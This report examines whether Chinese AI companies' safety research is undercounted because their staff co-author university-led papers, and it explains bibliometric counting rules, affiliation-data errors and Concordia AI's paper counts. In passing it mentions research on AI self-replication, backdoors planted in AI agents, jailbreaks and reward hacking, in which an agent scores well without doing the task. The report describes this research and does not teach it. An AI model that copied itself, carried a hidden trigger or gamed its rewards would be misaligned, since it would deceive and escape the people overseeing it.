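# Company–University Co-authorship and the Safety Research of Chinese AI Companies

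## What the hidden-channel claim says and who is involved

Company–university co-authorship, in which company employees and academics publish a research paper together, is common in computer science. In China, it matters for working out who studies the dangers of advanced AI. Chinese companies build models close to the best in the world, yet universities and state-backed laboratories publish most Chinese papers on the safety of such models. One explanation, the hidden-channel claim, is that the companies do more safety research than they appear to, because their staff work on university-led papers that surveys of the field then credit to the university.

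At least seven Chinese developers now make models that are strong at coding, reasoning and acting as agents, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They release these models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Most of the safety papers come from outside these companies. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 research groups it singled out as important, 20 were at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

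The companies have also published little about the safety of their own products. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety-test results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Product test results are not research papers, and the companies may have run tests that they kept private, so the figure does not establish who does safety research. The figure is also becoming outdated. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, noted that Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.

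### The three parts of the claim

The hidden-channel claim combines three statements, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Co-authorship: company staff co-author safety papers that a university leads. The papers themselves are the evidence, since authors list their employers under the title.
2. Undercounting: published counts leave out the company's part. To test this, one has to know the rule by which a count assigns credit, and then see how many company authors the rule drops.
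3. Ownership: the work is the company's own, because the company chose it, paid for it or used the result. Author lines rarely settle this. The evidence has to come from funding acknowledgements, the terms of internships, the companies' reports on their models, or people who know how a project began.

A company and a university can co-author a paper that is neither missing from a count of the company's papers nor clearly the company's own work. Suppose a doctoral student starts a paper on deception by language models, spends a summer at an internet company, and finishes the paper there under her professor's direction. She lists both the university and the company, so anyone who records every affiliation will count the paper for the company. But the professor chose the topic and the student would have written the paper anyway, so it is hard to call the work the company's own, even though the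 company paid her for three months of it.

Company involvement can likewise be undercounted even when the company does not own the research. A count based only on the first author's institution misses a company engineer listed in the middle. But that engineer may only have arranged computing time, so the omission does not show that the count missed a company research programme.

Author lines also miss studies that a company commissions but does not co-author. Thorbecke reports that DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of the risk that its V4 Pro model might escape human control. If an outside group published such a study under its own name alone, a search for company authors would miss it, even though the company had chosen the question. So a low number of company-linked papers (papers on which at least one author lists a company) does not prove that companies commission no safety work.

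Of the three tests of ownership, choice of topic is the strongest, because it shows that the company wanted the question answered. Payment is weaker evidence, since companies also fund academics for recruitment and goodwill. Use of the result proves little by itself, because any developer can use a method from any published paper.

The puzzle has other possible answers that don't involve hidden work. In the United States, independent nonprofits built much of the safety field. China has no comparable sector, and universities do the equivalent work, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a two-week visit in July 2026. The companies may also not be very interested in safety research. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of Shanghai's annual AI conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that the leading Chinese developers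 treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority in its own right.

Staff numbers also support this, though only weakly. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, guess that the main Chinese companies each have five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. They run a safety community whose students often work at these companies, but they were also seeking money to fill the gap they describe. If the guess is roughly right, a team that small has good reason to work through a university but very few people to do it with.

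### The institutions

Ten companies matter most here.

| Company | Main business | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing | Qwen |
| ByteDance | Short video; developer of TikTok | Doubao, Seed |
| Tencent | Games and the messaging app WeChat | Hunyuan, now Hy |
| Baidu | Web search | Ernie |
| Ant Group | Payments (Alipay); an Alibaba affiliate | Ling |
| DeepSeek | AI developer that grew out of a hedge fund | DeepSeek V and R series |
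| Moonshot | AI developer in Beijing | Kimi |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | AI developer with roots at Tsinghua University | GLM |
| MiniMax | AI developer in Shanghai | MiniMax M series |
| StepFun | AI developer in Shanghai | Step |

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Ant Group are large companies whose research departments publish on many subjects, so most of the co-authorship probably involves them. Some of their safety work is already publicly known. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) listed ByteDance's Responsible AI team among the 11 most important Chinese safety groups of the time, alongside mainly university groups, though the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States. Ant Group employees were the main writers of an international standard for testing the security of language models, which appeared in April 2024, but a count of papers would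 not include it.

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun exist mainly to build models, but they differ a good deal. For example, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Graylin and colleagues.

Tsinghua University in Beijing is the most central of the universities involved. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as the nucleus of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that represents China among the world's government-backed AI safety institutes. The association's telephone number and address are both at Tsinghua. The university also has several technical groups, including one under Huang Minlie that works on conversational AI. At Peking University, also in Beijing, Yang Yaodong works on alignment, the problem of getting a model to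 act as people intend. A language-processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai has published on watermarks for machine-written text and on the safety of models that use software tools.

Shanghai AI Laboratory fits neither category. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a think-tank survey of government-linked bodies, describes it as a government-backed research institution that mainly exists to support the Chinese AI industry and whose stated focus is not safety. It nonetheless co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's latest count, EconoTimes reports. It trains its own models and has commercial operations, so counting it as industry or academia can noticeably change the balance between the two.

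### Which research counts as safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese institutions use it for several kinds of work. Company staff have very different reasons for taking part in each kind.

Frontier safety is research on severe risks from the most capable general models, such as deception, loss of human control, and help with biological or cyber attacks. A typical topic is self-replication. Researchers give a model control of a computer and test whether it can set up a working copy of itself without human help. The Cognitive Revolution mentions a December 2024 Chinese paper on this, and Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* lists a later attempt to quantify the behaviour in AI agents.

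Content security means keeping a model's output within Chinese content rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued content-security standards in March 2025. They list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly, as China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains. A paper in this area might present a faster way to generate such questions, or a filter that catches politically sensitive answers. A company must pass the regulator's review before it can legally launch a model in China, so every developer has to do some content-security work, whether or not it publishes any.

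Ordinary alignment training makes a model follow instructions and avoid offensive or useless answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. A typical paper would propose a way to get the same effect from fewer comparisons. Companies need this work for commercial reasons, because a chatbot is barely usable without it.

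The ambiguity of *anquan* has already led to one disagreement about what the companies meant. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took it as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project was sceptical and read the pledge as putting political security first, noting that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the content standards. The sceptical reading fits the industry's habits at the time. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the industry associations' safety committees concentrated on content and data security.

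Some papers do not fall clearly on one side. Researchers from Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI team studied backdoors in AI agents, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to make the agent misbehave later. They successfully attacked agents that shop on the web and agents that use software tools. Concordia counted this work as frontier safety because its definition includes resistance to deliberate attack. But a company that runs a payment and shopping app would want to know about such attacks even if it had never considered catastrophic risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark, a set of test questions, is mixed in a different way because it covers both standard principles of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony.

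If safety is defined broadly, company authors should be easy to find, and finding them would show only that companies do what regulation and the market already require. The hidden-channel claim is interesting mainly for frontier safety, where neither pressure has been strong, though that may be changing. Thorbecke notes that the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a Chinese policy document from September 2026, explicitly adds loss of control to its list of risks. Companies may come to treat that risk as a compliance issue too.

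### How to read an author line

Computer scientists follow loose conventions about the order of names on a paper. The first author usually did most of the work and is often a doctoral student. The last author is usually the senior researcher who runs the group, finds the money and approves the direction. Concordia relied on this convention in *The State of AI Safety in China*, collecting the last two or three names on each paper as the people who "likely guided the research". The corresponding author, usually marked with an envelope or an asterisk, answers questions about the paper and takes responsibility for it. This is often also the last author, though a paper can have several corresponding authors. Together these positions identify the lead institution, where the group that directed the paper is based.

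These conventions do not always hold. Some papers list authors alphabetically, as large companies often do in technical reports with a hundred or more names, and an author's position then carries no information. A senior researcher may also be listed last as a courtesy.

Symbols beside authors' names matter as much for the hidden-channel claim. They can mean that two or more authors contributed equally, in which case the order of those names means little. If the second of two equal contributors works at a company, counting only first authors will miss the company's half of the main work.

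Superscript numbers on a paper link each author to one or more institutions. An author with two numbers has a dual affiliation, but readers cannot tell from the numbers why. The author may be a student on an internship, a professor with a part-time company post, an employee studying for a doctorate, or someone who changed jobs before the paper came out. Only the employee clearly counts as company staff for the purposes of the claim.

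Interns' company ties are the hardest to trace. A footnote often states that the student did the work during an internship at a named company. Some interns also list the company as an affiliation, but others list only their university, so a database built from affiliations will miss the company's involvement. If counts do miss a lot of company work, intern papers are a likely place to find it.

A hypothetical paper with four authors shows how much a reader can learn from these marks. The first author is a student who lists a university and a company, with a footnote about an internship. The second, another student at the university, is marked as an equal contributor. The third works at the company, and the fourth is a professor at the university and the corresponding author. Company staff clearly co-authored the paper, and the university clearly led it. Whether the work was the company's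 own depends on what the third author did. That person may have proposed the topic and supervised the intern every day, or may have only provided access to a computing cluster. The author line would look the same in both cases. If the third author were also a corresponding author, the case that the company directed the work would be much stronger.

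## How counting papers by affiliation assigns credit

Counting papers by affiliation requires a rule for assigning credit to the institutions listed on each paper. Depending on the rule, the companies' share of the same hundred papers can be 5% or 30%. The undercounting part of the hidden-channel claim is about these rules, so they need explaining before any published figure.

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has no standard rule for assigning credit for papers. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32 rules. She also cites an earlier check of 99 bibliometric studies, which found that the choice of rule could have affected the results in about two thirds of them. Many studies do not explain their choice.

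### Four counting rules

Whole counting, also called full counting, gives every institution on a paper one full credit, however many of its people took part. For an institution i, the total is

W(i) = number of papers on which at least one author lists i

Fractional counting gives each paper a single credit. The authors share it equally, and an author with several institutions splits their portion equally among them. On a paper with n authors, institution i receives

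f(i) = (1/n) × (1/k₁ + 1/k₂ + …)

The brackets contain one term for each author who lists i, and k is the number of institutions that author lists. The institution's total, F(i), is the sum of f(i) over all papers.

Some studies instead divide the credit equally among institutions. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, give the example of a paper with nine authors from one organisation and one from another. Dividing the credit by organisation gives each organisation 0.5, while dividing it by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1. They prefer dividing by author or address, on the reasonable assumption that nine people usually contribute more than one person does.

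First-author counting gives the whole credit to the first author's first-listed institution. A close relative gives the credit to the corresponding author's institution.

Group-based counting credits papers to named research groups, usually through the senior researcher. For example, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* lists a research group as key if one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers. A company team can qualify by regularly supervising such work, but not by having its engineers appear as middle authors on university papers, even twenty of them.

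*Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025) describes whole counting as measuring participation, which is either yes or no, and fractional counting as measuring actual contribution. Neither method measures ownership, and neither do the compromises between them. Under one compromise, a university with two of a paper's five authors receives 0.63, the square root of its share, instead of 1 under whole counting or 0.4 under fractional counting.

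### An invented paper with ten authors

Suppose a paper on deceptive behaviour in language models has ten authors. The first is a student who lists a university and then a company. Six authors list only the university, including the last author, the professor who runs the group. The other three, listed in the middle, are two company employees and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

| Rule | University | Company | Shanghai AI Laboratory |
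|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Fractional, by organisation | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| First-author | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Group-based | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under fractional counting by author, the two employees bring the company 0.1 each and the student brings half of 0.1, which makes 0.25.

Some of these results depend on the order in which authors or affiliations are listed. If the student had listed the company first, first-author counting would have given the company full credit and the university none for the same research. If one of the company employees had been listed ninth instead of fifth, Concordia's method would have counted the paper towards the three that the company's team needs.

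Even fractional counts depend on small decisions about dual affiliations. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) assigned each author to one institution, preferring the companies and universities they were tracking. If they had tracked this company but not this university, the student would have counted entirely for the company, giving it 0.3. If they had tracked the university but not the company, the company would have received 0.2.

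### An invented set of 100 papers

Suppose a survey collects 100 safety papers, and each paper's first author belongs to the institution that leads it. Companies lead five of the papers, and company staff make up 70% of the authors on those five on average. Universities lead another 25 that have some company authors, and company staff make up 25% of the authors on those on average. The other 70 have no company authors.

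| Papers | Number | Average company share | Company credit: whole | Fractional | First-author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-led | 5 | 0.70 | 5 | 3.50 | 5 |
| University-led with company authors | 25 | 0.25 | 25 | 6.25 | 0 |
| No company authors | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 30 | 9.75 | 5 |

The company share is therefore 30%, 9.75% or 5%.

First-author counting gives companies no credit for the 25 university-led papers, which account for almost two thirds of their fractional credit (6.25 of 9.75). Group-based counting also leaves out these papers, and it can leave out the company-led ones too. If the five company-led papers came from five separate teams, no team would reach a three-paper threshold, and a list of key groups would include no company.

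Whole counting overstates the companies' part, because a paper with one company engineer among twenty authors counts as much as one that a company team wrote alone. It also counts joint papers more than once. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes the common criticism that the credits add up to more than the number of papers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 papers, reports that 87% have academic authors and about 20% have industry authors. At least 7% must have both, so the two figures are not shares of one total.

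The overlap also affects percentages. In the invented set, companies appear on 30 of 100 papers. If all five company-led papers also have university authors, universities appear on all 100, and the two groups receive 130 credits in total. Companies then have 23% of the credits, even though they appear on 30% of the papers.

Fractional counting is a sensible compromise for measuring contribution, but it assumes that all authors did equal work. It therefore gives too little credit to a company whose one author designed the experiments, and too much to a company that added three managers as authors.

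The meaning of a low company figure therefore depends on the counting rule. A low first-author or group-based figure is no evidence against the hidden channel, since those rules leave out the papers in question. A low whole count is strong evidence against it, provided the affiliation data are sound, because a paper is counted if it has even one company author. A high whole count shows only that company staff took part. The same 30% would result from 25 company-led papers and five university-led ones, and there would then be little hidden work to find. First-author counting would show the difference, since it would give the companies 25% instead of 5%. The gap between the two counts is therefore the most informative figure, and readers can calculate it only if a survey publishes both.

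### What studies of industry in AI research have found

No large study has applied all of these rules to Chinese safety papers, but several have measured industry's presence in AI research more broadly.

Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, used whole affiliations but sorted papers into three non-overlapping groups. Among AI papers in journals and conferences since 2012, they found about 72,000 with university authors and no company, 3,800 with both, and 1,500 from companies alone. About 7% of the papers therefore had company authors, and more than 70% of these were joint work with universities. This sorting avoids double counting and keeps joint work visible, but it does not show who led that work.

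*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) looks at who led joint papers. It uses author lines extracted from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. Academic and company authors wrote 1,919 of these papers together, or about 9%. Companies alone wrote fewer than 300, and the other 18,353 involved no company. Since about 2012, roughly 80% of the joint papers have had an academic first author.

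This is probably the most useful general figure for the hidden-channel claim. If safety papers follow the same pattern, counting papers by first author will miss about four out of five joint papers.

Chinese institutions are prominent in the same data. Alibaba appears on 544 joint papers, Tencent on 203 and Baidu on 44. Among universities, Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Peking have the most. Microsoft Research Asia has the highest company total, 612, but it is a laboratory in China that belongs to an American company, so any count needs to separate "company-linked" from "Chinese company".

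The co-authorship part of the claim therefore describes something common across AI research. It is less clear whether the joint work serves the companies. Yamauchi and Katsurai trained a language model to tell the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers without company authors. It was right about 61% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give about 50%. They suggest that companies' practical needs may not have much effect on the content of joint papers. That is consistent with universities often setting the topic, but an abstract is a poor guide to why someone started a project, and a company might want the research that academics already do.

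Strauss and colleagues counted safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, all American except Google DeepMind, from January 2020 to March 2025. With fractional counting, 16% of the companies' generative AI papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'.

Fractional counting unexpectedly shifted the balance toward the companies. Across all generative AI papers, the raw totals were 6,104 for the universities and 2,157 for the companies, or about 2.8 to 1. The adjusted totals were 3,578 and 1,527, or about 2.3 to 1. The universities lost more because they shared more of their papers with outsiders. Fractional counting therefore lowers the paper count of any company with outside co-authors, but it can raise that company's share of the total.

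Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies and universities they studied, though their comparison would miss papers the companies wrote with other universities. If American safety research does have fewer joint papers than Chinese AI research, the choice of counting rule will matter less for American companies, and comparing the two countries by first authors will put Chinese companies at a disadvantage.

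Two further studies show how much the share of papers linked to industry depends on what counts as a link. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023), in *The Elephant in the Room*, searched 78,187 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced language models, for authors at the 100 largest listed technology companies. The share with at least one such author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. It was higher at the field's main conferences, about 20% at ACL and 25% at EMNLP between 2019 and 2021.

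Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company funding in the acknowledgements instead of using affiliations. They covered about 49,800 papers at ten leading AI conferences. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. At ACL and EMNLP combined, the share was 11% between 2018 and 2022, roughly half what the affiliation search found there. The periods and lists of companies differ, so the comparison is rough.

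A company funds its researchers' work by paying their salaries, but few authors would thank their employer for this in the acknowledgements. A professor may thank a company for a grant on a paper with no company authors. A study that uses only affiliations or only acknowledgements will miss papers that can be identified only from the other.

### Where the data go wrong

All the counting rules assume that the affiliations in the data are complete and correct. They often are not, and most of the errors reduce the companies' share of the credit.

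The most obvious problem is that one company can appear under several names. Alibaba researchers may sign as Alibaba Group, DAMO Academy (its research institute) or Tongyi Lab (the team behind Qwen). A program without a list of these names will count one company as several, or fail to classify it as a company. Yamauchi and Katsurai began with 25,581 different institution names and matched 22,408 of them to 2,648 institutions in a registry. For the rest they combined three automatic checks, and four people spent about 35 hours on the cases where the checks disagreed.

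One of those checks could easily mistake a company for a university. If a name was not on an existing list, the check labelled it academic when it contained certain strings of letters, including "Academ", so DAMO Academy would be labelled academic. The other two checks and the human review were meant to catch such mistakes, but a quicker survey might use keywords alone.

Ant Group is an affiliate of Alibaba, so whether to count its papers as Alibaba's is more a question of definition than of spelling. Merging the two raises Alibaba's total and leaves the industry total almost unchanged. The industry total is too low only when a count fails to recognise a name as a company. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found a similar problem with hospitals and shared research centres, which two large databases assigned differently even when they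 had identified the affiliation correctly.

In the database that Färber and Tampakis used, more than half of the authors had no recorded affiliation, and they could not match about 20% of the remaining authors to an organisation in their registry. Among tens of thousands of papers, they found only 18 with an author who listed both a university and a company, so the database was probably missing many second affiliations. This error would directly affect how interns and part-time professors are counted.

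OpenAlex, a free database that many newer studies use, has similar gaps. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, report that affiliations are frequently missing. They also found affiliations that had been wrongly added. In one record, the software had added organisations from the paper's funding section to the author's affiliation, along with an unrelated South Korean drug company. Such an error could make a company that only gave a grant appear to have supplied an author. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely used annual survey, takes its publication data from OpenAlex, so its totals have some of these problems. It also covers only papers in English.

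Coverage of Chinese-language journals is particularly poor. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, checked 1,987 leading Chinese-language journals and found that OpenAlex included 37% of the journals and 24% of their articles. This gap probably matters little for frontier safety, where Chinese researchers mostly write in English for international conferences. It could matter more for content security, which has a domestic audience.

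Databases can also miss what companies publish themselves. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex and had to collect them from the company's website. They also missed a well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Their data included only an earlier version under another title, without those citations. Färber and Tampakis excluded everything outside journals and conferences, which would remove a technical report that a company had only posted online. These errors hide work that companies publish under their own names, so they can make companies look inactive even if no hidden channel exists.

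The result also depends on which companies are counted. Abdalla and colleagues took their 100 companies from a stock-exchange list and acknowledge that it may omit private companies and some large non-American ones. ByteDance was privately held at the time, so a paper whose only company affiliation was ByteDance would have counted as having no industry author.

A paper's author list often doesn't show who provided money or computing. Abdalla and colleagues checked the CVs and websites of 681 authors from the ACL 2022 conference. Of the Chinese faculty with enough information online, 69% had at some point received industry funding. Among the Chinese students, 75% had held a company scholarship or an internship. A researcher without a company affiliation may therefore still have company ties, but these figures cover whole careers and don't show that a company supported any particular paper.

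Internships are hard to trace even by hand. When Abdalla and colleagues had a second person recheck 20 authors, the two readers agreed 71% of the time on whether an author had done a company internship, and only 43% of the time on the exact list of companies. Most disagreements arose because one reader had found information that the other had not, so counts of interns are likely to be too low.

Acknowledgements are a better source for individual papers, but authors do not have to list all the support they received, so Gnewuch and Ruas treat their funding data as a lower bound. Computing is probably the least visible contribution, since a company can let a student use its cluster without a formal grant, and a database of funders has no obvious place to record that.

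State-backed laboratories are the last difficulty, and a large one for China. FAU's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory*, an entry in a German university's research database, lists the institution as a "research facility". Yamauchi and Katsurai counted every institution as academic unless the registry listed it as a company, so their method would count the laboratory as academic. Färber and Tampakis kept only companies and degree-granting institutions, so their method would exclude the laboratory. Someone who considered its models and commercial operations might count it as industry. For the invented paper with ten authors, these three choices would give academia 0.75, 0.65 and 0.65 of the credit, and industry 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35, respectively. Giving such laboratories their own category is safest.

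### Six facts to record for each paper

Better data would not settle who owned the work. For a small set of papers, it is more useful to read each one and record six facts.

1. Who leads the paper. If the first, last and corresponding authors point to different institutions, the record should show it instead of forcing a single answer.
2. How many of the authors list a company. "Three of ten, one of them a student who also lists a university" is more informative than 0.25, and anyone can calculate the other counts from it.
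3. Any note about internships or contributions. A contribution statement is the more useful of the two, because it may show whether the company author had the idea, ran the experiments or only commented on a draft.
4. Who provided the money and the computing. Company grants, cloud credits and access to hardware belong here, as do public grants, which suggest that the project had backing of its own.
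5. Which model the researchers studied. A test of an open-weight Qwen model does not imply help from Alibaba. Access to an unreleased model, internal training data or user logs is different, because the company has to grant it.
6. Whether the company later used the result. The evidence might be a citation in a model report, a safety test that the company adopted, or a description of the method in the training of a released model. The record should include the date.

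## What published counts show about companies

The view that universities dominate Chinese frontier safety research is based largely on the work of Concordia AI, which publishes a monthly count of papers and a list of key research groups. Papers co-authored by companies and universities affect the count and the list differently.

### Concordia's paper totals

For *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 that had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". The criterion did not depend on employer, so Concordia counted a paper whether Tsinghua or Alibaba led it, and it did not divide credit among institutions.

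The average was six papers a month for the first seven months and nearly 15 for the next six. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a newsletter review of 2024, gave an average of 18 a month for that year. The rise continued in EconoTimes's reported figures of about 36 papers for June 2025 and about 57 for April 2026. These figures are for single months, though, and researchers post many preprints around conference deadlines, so timing may explain part of the almost 60% increase between them.

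These totals can still miss company research for reasons unrelated to co-authorship. Concordia included only papers on frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models of roughly the GPT-3.5 class or above, and on AI models for scientific research. It acknowledged that this excluded many safety papers on smaller models. It also left out the security of model weights, data security and the physical security of AI facilities, all of which companies have obvious reasons to study. If Tencent engineers published a paper on a small classifier that screens a chatbot's answers, or on preventing the theft of a model, Concordia would probably exclude it even if it had no academic co-author.

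However, the rule is broad in the risks it covers, because it selects papers mainly by the kind of model they study and less by how severe the risk is. Concordia AI's alignment category includes improvements to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its robustness category includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. In its review of 2024, Concordia AI expected both topics to keep producing many papers. Some of the 57 papers are therefore likely to be about making chatbots behave well in ordinary use, and a company's name on one of them would be weak evidence that the company is interested in research on deception or loss of control.

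### How companies get onto the list of key groups

Companies can pass Concordia's test for a key group, which requires one researcher to appear near the end of the author list on at least three papers. *The State of AI Safety in China* listed 11 key groups, down from 13 in October 2023, because Concordia had made the test stricter. Concordia dropped five groups, merged two Tsinghua groups whose relevant work was led by Huang Minlie, and added four, including ByteDance's Responsible AI team.

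According to Concordia AI, two of the 11 were private company labs, almost certainly the ByteDance team and Microsoft Research Asia. The ByteDance researchers worked in the United States and Microsoft is American, so in May 2024 the list seems to have included no team doing safety research in China for a Chinese company.

| Date of list | Key groups | Company labs |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 11 | 2 |
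| December 2024 | 24 | 5 |
| July 2026 | 28 | At most 8 |

The last figure is an upper limit. EconoTimes reported that 20 of the 28 groups were at universities, which leaves eight at companies and state-backed laboratories combined. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory was on the 2024 list and is probably still one of the eight. The number of company groups has therefore risen by at most three since the end of 2024, and probably by fewer, while the number of papers a month has roughly tripled.

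The increase from two company labs to five during 2024 may also be less significant than it looks. Concordia AI suggested that the growth in the number of groups could mean more Chinese researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. But its monthly averages imply that the database grew from about 130 papers in May to about 270 in December. If Concordia applied the three-paper test to everything since April 2023, many groups would have qualified simply because more time had passed. A team that publishes two safety papers a year would fail the test after one year and pass it after two.

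The test suits universities better than companies. Professors are usually listed last on their laboratory's papers, so three safety papers from one professor's laboratory will normally be enough. Companies often spread supervision among several managers, who may also move between teams. If four managers at Alibaba each supervised two safety papers, none of them would reach three, even if Alibaba staff had written all eight papers without outside help.

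A joint paper can also count towards a company's three papers if the company's senior researcher is named just before the professor. The list mainly misses engineers and interns, who are rarely named near the end of an author list.

Concordia's figure for Shanghai AI Laboratory, about one in ten papers, is a whole count that includes papers led by other institutions, so it is not comparable to the list of 20 university groups. If ByteDance staff had also co-authored one paper in ten, but always as middle authors, ByteDance would match the laboratory on co-authorship and still be absent from the list. The share of Concordia's papers with an author from each large company would test the undercounting part of the hidden-channel claim much better than the list can.

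New company work also takes time to affect the list. October 2026 issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task. A new department cannot become a key group until one of its researchers has supervised three papers, and it may choose not to publish any.

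### A small recount

Concordia's descriptions of individual papers allow a rough recount. *The State of AI Safety in China* names the institutions responsible for each piece of work in its section on notable technical research, nearly all of which dates from the six months before May 2024. The section covers 24 papers and projects, counting each once.

The recount applies three rules to the institutions that Concordia named: whole counting, fractional counting by organisation, and, as a substitute for first-author counting, a rule that gives all the credit to the institution named first.

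| Credit goes to | Whole | Fractional | First-named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Microsoft Research Asia | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Universities and other institutes | 21 | 19 | 19 |

Chinese companies account for 21% of the items under whole counting, 17% under fractional counting and 12.5% under the first-named rule. The two items that companies lose under the first-named rule are joint papers with universities. One is the study of backdoors in AI agents by Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI team. In the other, a Tsinghua group and RealAI, a Beijing AI company, tested whether altered images could fool Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

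Three items are credited to Chinese companies under every counting rule, and all three came from ByteDance's Responsible AI team. Two are on unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular information, and one is on watermarks for machine-written text. Because the ByteDance researchers were in the United States, only the two joint papers could involve a Chinese company's staff in China. This fits the hidden-channel claim quite well, since companies working in China appear in this sample, if at all, only through university-led papers.

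But two papers out of 24 is a small contribution, and both are about resisting deliberate attacks, which has direct commercial uses. Concordia also named both companies in its descriptions, so readers would know that they took part. Their contribution is left out only when someone reduces the research to a list of leading groups.

The sample has clear weaknesses. Concordia chose the items because they were notable, and the period ended more than two years ago, when Chinese companies' models were further behind than they are now. Concordia probably named only the main institutions, so a paper described as Fudan's could also have had an author who was an intern or engineer at a company. The count of five is therefore a minimum for Chinese companies. Repeating the recount on the full database, using the affiliations printed on each paper, would be far more reliable.

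### Why country totals cannot hide company work

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, tracks AI safety research by country. Its data page *AI safety* counts an English-language article for a country if at least one author belongs to an organisation there. From 2019 to 2024, the United States had 11,829 such articles (21% of the world total), China had 6,772 (12%), and Germany was third with 2,588.

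A paper led by Tsinghua adds one to China's total whether or not it has Zhipu co-authors. Even if company staff had co-authored all 6,772 Chinese articles, the total would be the same. The hidden-channel claim can therefore change how much credit Chinese companies and universities each receive, but it cannot explain why China as a whole publishes less safety research than the United States.

Co-authorship with universities also cannot explain why safety makes up a relatively small share of Chinese AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that Chinese authors were less common, relative to American authors, in AI safety than in AI research overall. Since the comparison included all Chinese institutions, counting university papers as company papers would not change the result. The shortfall must have another explanation, such as funding, interest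 or the Observatory's definition of safety.

That definition is much broader than Concordia's. China's 6,772 articles over six years average about 94 a month, at least five times Concordia's monthly average for 2024. The difference in 2024 was probably larger, because China's annual output grew by 365% over the six years. Many of the additional articles probably concern the reliability of ordinary AI systems, where company authors may well be more common. A company's total in the Observatory's data would therefore be a poor measure of its frontier safety work.

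The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026, provides data on companies as well as countries. If it counts papers for companies as it does for countries, a Tsinghua-led paper with one Zhipu author counts fully for Zhipu, so a low company total would be hard to attribute to universities leading joint papers. Missing affiliations could still lower the total, and the Observatory warns that errors in its underlying data carry over into its figures.

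Citations also favour the United States. American safety articles from 2019 to 2024 had an average of 48.1 citations each, against 35.5 for Chinese ones. An earlier analysis, Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, found that 58% of the most-cited tenth of articles had American authors and 20% had Chinese authors. Citations depend on language, reputation and professional networks as well as quality, so the difference does not mean that the Chinese work was worse. However, article counts alone make the two countries look closer in influence than they are.

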